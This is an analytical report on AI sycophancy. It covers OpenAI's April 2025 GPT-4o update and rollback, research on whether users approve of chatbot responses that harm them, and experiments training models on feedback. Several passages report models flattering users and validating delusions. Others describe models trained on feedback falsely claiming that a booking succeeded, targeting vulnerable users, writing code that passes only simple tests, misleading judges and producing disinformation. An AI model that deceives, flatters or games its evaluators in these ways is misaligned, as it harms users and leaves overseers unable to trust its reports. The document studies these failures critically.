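The A/B test could not fill the gap because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test. The company's two good results therefore came largely from the same source of information.

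### The decision to launch

Engineers had made many versions of the April update, each trained slightly differently, and put the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety into A/B tests. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, was less happy. One member said HH felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

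OpenAI later said it had to choose between launching an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests and holding it back based only on the subjective impressions of some expert testers. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model," and a week later said this was the wrong decision.

The habits of technical organizations help explain the decision. Lambert estimated that the checks produced hundreds of signals, nearly all of them good, and observed that researchers and engineers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was stricter in his essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He argued that if expert testers feel something is wrong and nobody yet knows why, the company must find out before it can consider launching.

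Bayes' rule supports Mowshowitz here. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an update has made its model more sycophantic. Because users enjoy agreement, a more sycophantic model wins the A/B test 80 percent of the time and any other model wins 60 percent of the time. The update wins. The probability that it has not become more sycophantic is now

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.43

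or 43 percent, so the company should be slightly more worried than before. Now add the experts. If they feel uneasy about half of the more sycophantic models and a tenth of the others, their unease lowers the figure to

0.43 × 0.1 / (0.43 × 0.1 + 0.57 × 0.5) = 0.13

or 13 percent. These numbers are invented too, and OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses. But for this particular flaw the winning A/B result was probably worth nothing as reassurance, and the testers' vague discomfort was the best evidence the company had.

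### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." The same day, he agreed with a user's complaint that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately" and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

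Users soon posted examples. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other exchanges were more worrying. According to Georgetown Law, when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In an announcement quoted by Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

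OpenAI restored an update from late March, known internally as GG, and told users that it had "more balanced behavior." But on April 27 Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates to GPT-4o were too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, without naming a source, that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

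The rollback removed the most extreme version of GPT-4o but left hundreds of millions of people with one that OpenAI's chief executive had already criticized. OpenAI adjusted that version's system prompt. The company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, acknowledges that such a change has less effect than retraining. On OpenAI's new sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its direct replacement scored 0.052.

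### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the Times agree on the main events. Both report that the A/B results were good, that experts were uneasy, that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at launch, and that it chose to follow the A/B results. They also agree that training gave too much weight to what users liked.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some felt that the model was "slightly off." The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries say a team had identified the problem and was discussing it by name. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the warning was as clear as the employees say, OpenAI overrode staff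 who had already identified the specific problem.

The other difference is that OpenAI does not say in its post that HH brought people back more often, although it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. The claim about HH comes from the four unnamed employees. Turley and the spokeswoman confirmed on the record that the company watches return rates, which makes the claim plausible but does not show how much return rates counted in the decision.

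Georgetown Law's open questions included who approved the launch and what internal messages show about what the company knew. Further records may answer them. In June 2026, state investigators demanded records on user engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

### Superstition, a missing test or a choice

The April decision only partly fits Levitt and March's idea of superstitious learning, because OpenAI was probably right that its changes had made users like the model more. Its mistake was to treat users' approval as a sign that the model behaved well, which is closer to gradually replacing one measure of success with another.

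Superstition may help explain why the company trusted user tests so much. GG had been a success by the usual standards. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that GG took second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer. It drew no public outcry on the scale of April's. A company that releases several such updates could easily come to believe that its tests catch bad behavior, when they catch only behavior that users dislike. However, neither account shows anyone at OpenAI reasoning this way.

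The lack of a test for sycophancy explains more, and OpenAI soon showed that it could build one. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, it found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. An A/B test can therefore reveal sycophancy if someone scores the responses as well as counting clicks. But such a test might have changed nothing in April unless a bad result could block the launch, because OpenAI went ahead despite warnings from its experts. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a launch.

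Some people think OpenAI chose growth over a known concern at launch. Eight states filed lawsuits in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cite the sycophancy of some models to support the allegation that the company worked to manipulate users and increase engagement. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said soon after the rollback that the behavior was unintended, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Lambert also rejected the charge of intent. He had talked to leading people who train model behavior at several laboratories, and wrote that they were not thinking about user retention at all.

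Lambert's evidence is about the people who train models, but a product team that watches return rates can decide which of those models the public gets. If engineers produce many candidates and the company picks the one users return to most, it will tend to select for sycophancy whenever sycophancy brings people back, even if no one involved wants a sycophantic model.

OpenAI's restoration of GG looks more like a deliberate choice than its launch of HH, when it misread conflicting evidence. By the time it restored GG, Altman had already said publicly that recent updates were too sycophantic. The company accepted this known flaw because it needed a working replacement within hours and valued GG's improvements in math and coding over its predecessors.

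### What public use caught and what it missed

People who favor releasing products in order to learn from them can point out that the public exposed the fault in about two days, after every internal check had failed to stop it. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, and no team of testers could have tried so many kinds of conversation. OpenAI itself wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone.

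The fault that users exposed was easy to see because the praise was obviously absurd and a screenshot could show it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users recognized sycophancy by its superlatives, and that some compared ChatGPT's answers with other models' answers, search results or books. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told his followers that people were talking about the problem because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant." He warned that more skillful flattery would be harder to detect.

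People whom the model drew into delusions were much less likely to complain, because they believed what it told them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some used ChatGPT for many hours every day, so they would have counted as successes in a tally of returning users. Case reports like these cannot establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis and how often the person was only using it when one occurred.

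Several of the harms also began before HH. Adam Raine, a California teenager, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), he died less than three weeks before OpenAI's statement on the rollback, which places his death before the release of HH. His parents sued in August, after which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which dates from June, alleges that GPT-4o confirmed a man's belief that he was Jesus Christ and answered his plea for help while posing as God on March 28, 2025, the day after the release of GG.

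The company had received its own hints in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or distress.

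A longer A/B test would probably not have caught these harms either. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a test gave the old and new versions to 10,000 users each, and the old version had this same rate, about seven of its users would show such signs. If the new version raised the rate by half, ten or eleven would, and a difference that small often arises by chance. The company would need to test far more users and have someone review their conversations with the model.

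## Do people approve of AI behavior that harms them?

The GPT-4o update was a single episode at one company. Since then, larger studies have compared people's opinions of an AI model's behavior with signs of how that behavior affected them. They show that people can approve of responses that work against their interests, but not how often this happens across all uses of AI.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

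The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a conversation makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs ahead of wildlife when they don't really feel that way, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

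Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They compare this to seeing a doctor. Patients depend on doctors for information and treatment, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but a doctor who acts in the patient's interest does no harm.

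One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on separate scales for beliefs, value judgments and actions. On the beliefs scale, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild and confirming a delusion was severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That standard is fairly loose on a four-level scale, since a grade of "moderate" would meet it whether the human had chosen "mild" or "severe."

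Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, they made up about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

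| What the conversation could distort | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where the distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Approval was higher in the middle column in every subject area, so the difference isn't just due to people rating personal conversations more favorably than coding sessions.

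The users who had adopted false beliefs are the most troubling group. Some told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some went on to end relationships or prepare public announcements. Most still held the false belief when the conversation ended. When users in this position give a thumbs-up, they mean it, and the company can't tell from the rating that anything is wrong.

Users gave lower ratings when they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached them to write. Some regretted it at once and said the message didn't sound like them. This shows that some users change their minds when they see the consequences, which a rating given earlier could not reflect. But the low ratings come partly from how the researchers found these cases. Regret was one of the main signs they looked for, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. The method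 would tend to miss someone who sent a damaging message and remained pleased with it. The result therefore doesn't show that ratings become accurate once people act on bad advice.

The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. They come from people who chose to give feedback, probably when a conversation was unusually good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so users might have liked Claude's patience or thoroughness rather than the part that could harm them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues argue more modestly that if users noticed and disliked disempowerment potential, the ratings should have shown it.

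The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the period, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. As models improved, users may have had fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the feedback. If so, a company that tracked its approval rate over those months would have been comparing different mixes of conversations.

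### What a preference model selected

Developers often train on the scores of a preference model instead of using clicks directly. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as to confirm a doubtful claim or decide what the user should do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering response and had another Claude model write 32 responses to each.

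The preference model then chose its favorite from N of these responses, a method called best-of-N sampling. The larger N is, the more the preference model's taste affects the result. Suppose a share q of the responses are disempowering. The probability that the chosen response is disempowering is

- q, if the preference model is indifferent to disempowerment;
- qᴺ, if it always avoids disempowering responses when it can;
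- 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, if it always prefers them.

With q at 0.4 and N at 4, these come to 40 percent, about 3 percent and 87 percent. The researchers compared the real preference model with both extremes and found that it behaved much like the indifferent one. The rate of disempowering responses did not change substantially as N grew.

This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since the preference model did not strongly favor these responses. But it did little to discourage them. If 40 percent of a model's responses to such requests had the problem, about 40 percent would still have it after selection. The company would need another reward or test to reduce that share.

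The result applies to requests the researchers picked because they were likely to draw bad responses, not to ordinary conversations. The model that graded the responses also sometimes gave different grades to ones that seemed equivalent. And the researchers used approval only to choose among finished responses, which is a milder use than training a model on it, as other researchers have tried.

### Advice that takes the user's side

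Ratings from everyday use cannot show what caused them, so researchers have also run experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

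People who received the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right, rating their own conduct 62 and 43 percent higher in the two imagined disputes and 25 percent higher in the real ones. They were also 28, 21 and 10 percent less willing, respectively, to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and reported 6 to 9 percent more trust in the AI. In the live conversations and in one of the imagined disputes, they also said they were 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. A company that ran this comparison as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and return visits would have launched the sycophantic model.

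Users' comments would not have been a reliable way to correct the mistake. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, and they described the model that criticized them in such terms about as often.

The extent of the harm from the sycophantic replies is less certain. Outsiders had judged who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.

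In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

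### A choice among three chatbots

A later set of studies included a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. Participants then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

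Of the 500 participants, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between about 50 and 59 percent. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

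So a company that let users vote would get a sycophantic product, even though 45 percent of them wanted something else. The votes would also be weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because participants chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, before they could act on the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in a separate trial with 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, and a control group had none. People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, felt better afterward and were more inclined to follow the advice. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

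This is a small difference on one exploratory measure. The trial found no difference in the time people spent with others or in their emotional well-being, and no loss of intellectual humility. It also used topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use may have weaker effects. But three weeks is a short time for a habit to affect someone's friendships.

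The trial is useful because it measured approval and a later outcome in the same people. They thought well of each conversation throughout, but by the end they were slightly less satisfied with the people around them than the neutral group was. A company that measured only approval would have seen a clear success.

### Heavy use

The OpenAI and MIT research that linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes had two parts. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to analyze more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe in detail a 28-day trial that 981 of its 2,539 recruits completed.

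The researchers asked participants in the trial to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They averaged just over five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it, though a company would normally be glad to find such trust in a customer survey.

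Fang and colleagues randomly assigned chatbot types and conversation topics, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused any of this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether participants would have done better without one.

A change to a product can apparently make people use it more without making them worse off. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that people randomly assigned a chatbot with an engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or a neutral voice. A company therefore cannot treat rising use as a sign of either harm or safety.

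Conversations on ChatGPT suggest that overall figures also mislead because they can hide a small group of users who behave differently from the rest. Phang and colleagues used software to detect emotional behavior among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature. Most of them rarely or never showed it, but a small group showed it in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend showed more of this behavior, but they were a minority even among heavy users.

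A company that looks only at average satisfaction can miss harm to a small group of users. Suppose 1 percent of a product's users are becoming unhealthily dependent on it, and the company measures satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone in that group gave the product 0 instead of 100, the average would fall by one point, which the company would hardly notice. Dependent users may well give high scores anyway.

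### Satisfied patients

Hospitals and insurers have relied on satisfaction surveys for much longer than AI companies have. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined nearly 52,000 American adults who had rated their doctors and their care, and compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department, but their odds of being admitted to a hospital were 12 percent higher. They also spent 8.8 percent more on health care overall and 9.1 percent more on prescription drugs.

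Among the roughly 36,000 people for whom the researchers could trace whether they had died, the most satisfied also died at a rate 26 percent higher than the least satisfied, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 53 percent.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary drugs, tests and hospital stays, all of which carry some risk. If so, they closely resemble a chatbot that earns good ratings by agreeing with its users. But poor health could also explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. People whose health is failing see their doctors more often, may come to appreciate them more, and are more likely to die whatever the doctors do. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic illness, self-rated health and earlier medical spending, but a survey cannot capture everything about how ill someone is. They also did not show that unnecessary treatment caused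 any of the deaths.

Other research is more favorable to patient surveys. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. Patients can judge some aspects of care well, such as whether a doctor listens or explains how to take a medicine, and these affect their health. Fenton and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that satisfied patients are getting the right treatment, but it is weak evidence that satisfying them is dangerous.

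### How often approval and welfare diverge

To find out how often people approve of AI behavior that harms them, researchers would need a representative sample of users, their ratings, and a later measure of how they were doing. No study described here has all three. Sharma and colleagues had many ratings, but these came from volunteers, and the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation. The experiments measured effects more directly but used topics and chatbots the researchers chose.

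Ratings may track users' interests well in much of what people do with AI. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations from December involved software development, where users can often run the program to see whether it works. The evidence that ratings diverge from users' interests comes mainly from personal advice, where users have no such test.

The number of people affected could still be large. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. They saw signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, about one in 2,100. They think this is probably an underestimate because many users would never come back to report what they did next. Both figures are based on one week of data from one company's product.

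### Users who want support

Some users reject the idea that agreeable answers harm them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analyzed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Roughly 10 percent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behavior. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued having a place where nobody judged them, and some said ChatGPT's support had helped them recognize abuse. One user compared this support to the unconditional positive regard that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

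About 9 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern, and 8 percent was about instructions people had written to make ChatGPT less agreeable. One user had relied on it for a startup and found that it supported even deliberately bad ideas. Others switched to a competing product or learned to skip over the compliments. These users would give a company accurate feedback about flattery, and some would spend their money on other products. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and estimated the percentages by counting words, so the figures do not show what most users think.

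People can also reasonably disagree about who should decide what is good for a user. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be making a sensible choice, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself. They say their results may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. The case for harm is strongest when users regret what they did or act on something false, and weaker when it depends on a researcher's view that a participant should have apologized.

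An AI model can be supportive without agreeing with the user, however. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the replies, so some participants read criticism in a warm, informal style and others read approval in a neutral one. Tone did not significantly change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how they rated the quality of the replies. Whether the reply took the user's side affected all three. A company could therefore keep its model's tone kind and stop it from endorsing whatever users have done, but it should expect somewhat lower ratings as a result.

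## What happens when AI is trained on signs of success?

A company can use ratings to measure how much people like a finished model, or it can train the model to get higher ratings. Once it has trained the model on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, further good ratings are no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate once people make it a target. The paper distinguishes between what developers want (such as a correct answer), what a hurried human judge approves, and the automatic score that stands in for the judge during training. A model can raise its automatic score, and may also win more approval from the human judge, without giving more correct answers.

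A simple model shows how much of a higher score is real. Suppose the score people give a response is the sum of its quality and its power to impress, and that these vary independently between responses, each following a bell curve. If training favors responses with high scores, the share of the gain that comes from better quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of impressiveness)

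If quality and impressiveness vary equally, half of the gain in score reflects better quality. But on a very hard question, nearly all of the model's possible answers may be wrong, while some sound much more convincing than others. If impressiveness has nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth of the gain reflects better quality. A company that sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart. The result can also be worse than the formula suggests, because flattery or invented evidence may raise the score while lowering quality.

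### Competing for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, directly on success in a simulated market. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model, playing 20 people with different biographies, commented on both and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the first model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared messages with the original product descriptions, candidate biographies and articles to look for false or harmful content.

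The table shows results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 percent of its contests with its untrained version.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresents the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
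| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. Bad behavior increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

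The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and tidier than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The two figures in each pair come from different trained models. The 14 percent rise also amounts to only about four more misleading pitches in 1,024, from about 23 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training.

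The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger. Posts with disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, and all three checks gave similar results. But Llama's posts became more accurate and won more contests, so competitive success does not always come with more falsehood.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models again won more contests. On average, misleading sales pitches increased by 18 percent and populist rhetoric by 19 percent, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The side effects therefore depended on the simulated audience, and a company can't assume that its simulation matches its real customers.

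El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. This was almost exactly what the simulation had predicted, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. The test did not show that people reward deception, because most of the trained model's pitches were not deceptive and nobody received a product. A customer whose silicone case turned out to be hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

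### Earlier experiments with users and judges

A year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, and repeatedly adjusted it to make responses with good feedback more likely and those with bad feedback less likely.

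In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. This is a credence-good problem on a short timescale, because users rate the model before they can find out whether the trip was booked.

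In another setting, which resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good feedback when the model encouraged a harmful habit, while others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their habits, while treating nearly everyone else properly. The descriptions of these users often implied that they were gullible, but Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on telling the model this.

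Harm to so few people is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests also missed the harm. At that same share of vulnerable users, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

Safety measures sometimes made the problem harder to see. When Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, making it up to three-quarters of the training data, the model scored better on the tests but behaved little better in the therapy setting. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the outright lies, but the model began discouraging people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

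These results depend on how the simulated users behaved. Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad conduct in certain situations, and they describe as unrealistic one setting in which harmful choices led to good experiences. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users give similar feedback. The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but they do not measure how much of it a real company receives.

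Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They used an automatic score during training, but then had people judge the results. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

After the models were trained, judges approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the work was correct hardly more often than before. On programming, the share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The training had rewarded the model when its programs passed two simple tests, because people checking code tend to write simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became harder to read, so judges relied even more on the tests.

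Later work has weakened the evidence about stories. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the original study's code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to under 500. In roughly 87 percent of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The model that scored its answers saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

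When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent and the earlier problem disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to what guessing would achieve but did not fall as the score rose. Missing information therefore explains much of the original result, though perhaps not all of it.

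Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and nobody has shown what the result would be without that flaw. The programming result is therefore in doubt but not refuted. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their correction suggests that this incentive matters most when the model can't do the task or the judge can't check it, because it is then hard to score higher honestly.

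### Training on the behavior of real users

Like OpenAI, Meta has trained models on signals from its own customers, and it has published more detailed evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which responses from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart-shaped "Love" reaction from users. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

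Hearts looked like a good measure at first. New users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. The predictions were also accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to get hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

Han and colleagues then compared three versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent for the version that gave them moderate weight and by 28 percent for the version that gave them high weight. In offline tests, the two versions' helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively, and safety scores also slipped.

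The most heavily trained version also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so a model could get more hearts by ending the conversation. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in every response.

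Initially, only about one response in a thousand got a heart. The 28 percent increase added about 280 hearts per million responses, while about 20,800 more responses per million contained "bye." A dashboard would have shown a large improvement in user satisfaction, even though much of the change in behavior was a habit users had not asked for.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write versions of advertisers' text that people would click on. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, click rates were 6.7 percent higher with this model than with an older one. Clearer writing or exaggeration could produce such a gain, and the click rate alone can't distinguish them. Advertisers could reject or edit the text before using it, a check that El and Zou's simulated sellers lacked.

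Other companies report that they can catch the side effects. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained social chatbots for engagement over 15 cycles in 15 months. It reports that problems such as needless refusals, a preachy tone and too many emoji reliably went away in later cycles. This is evidence in favor of learning from use. But anyone reading a conversation can see these faults, so fixing them is weaker evidence that companies can catch faults that users and reviewers don't notice.

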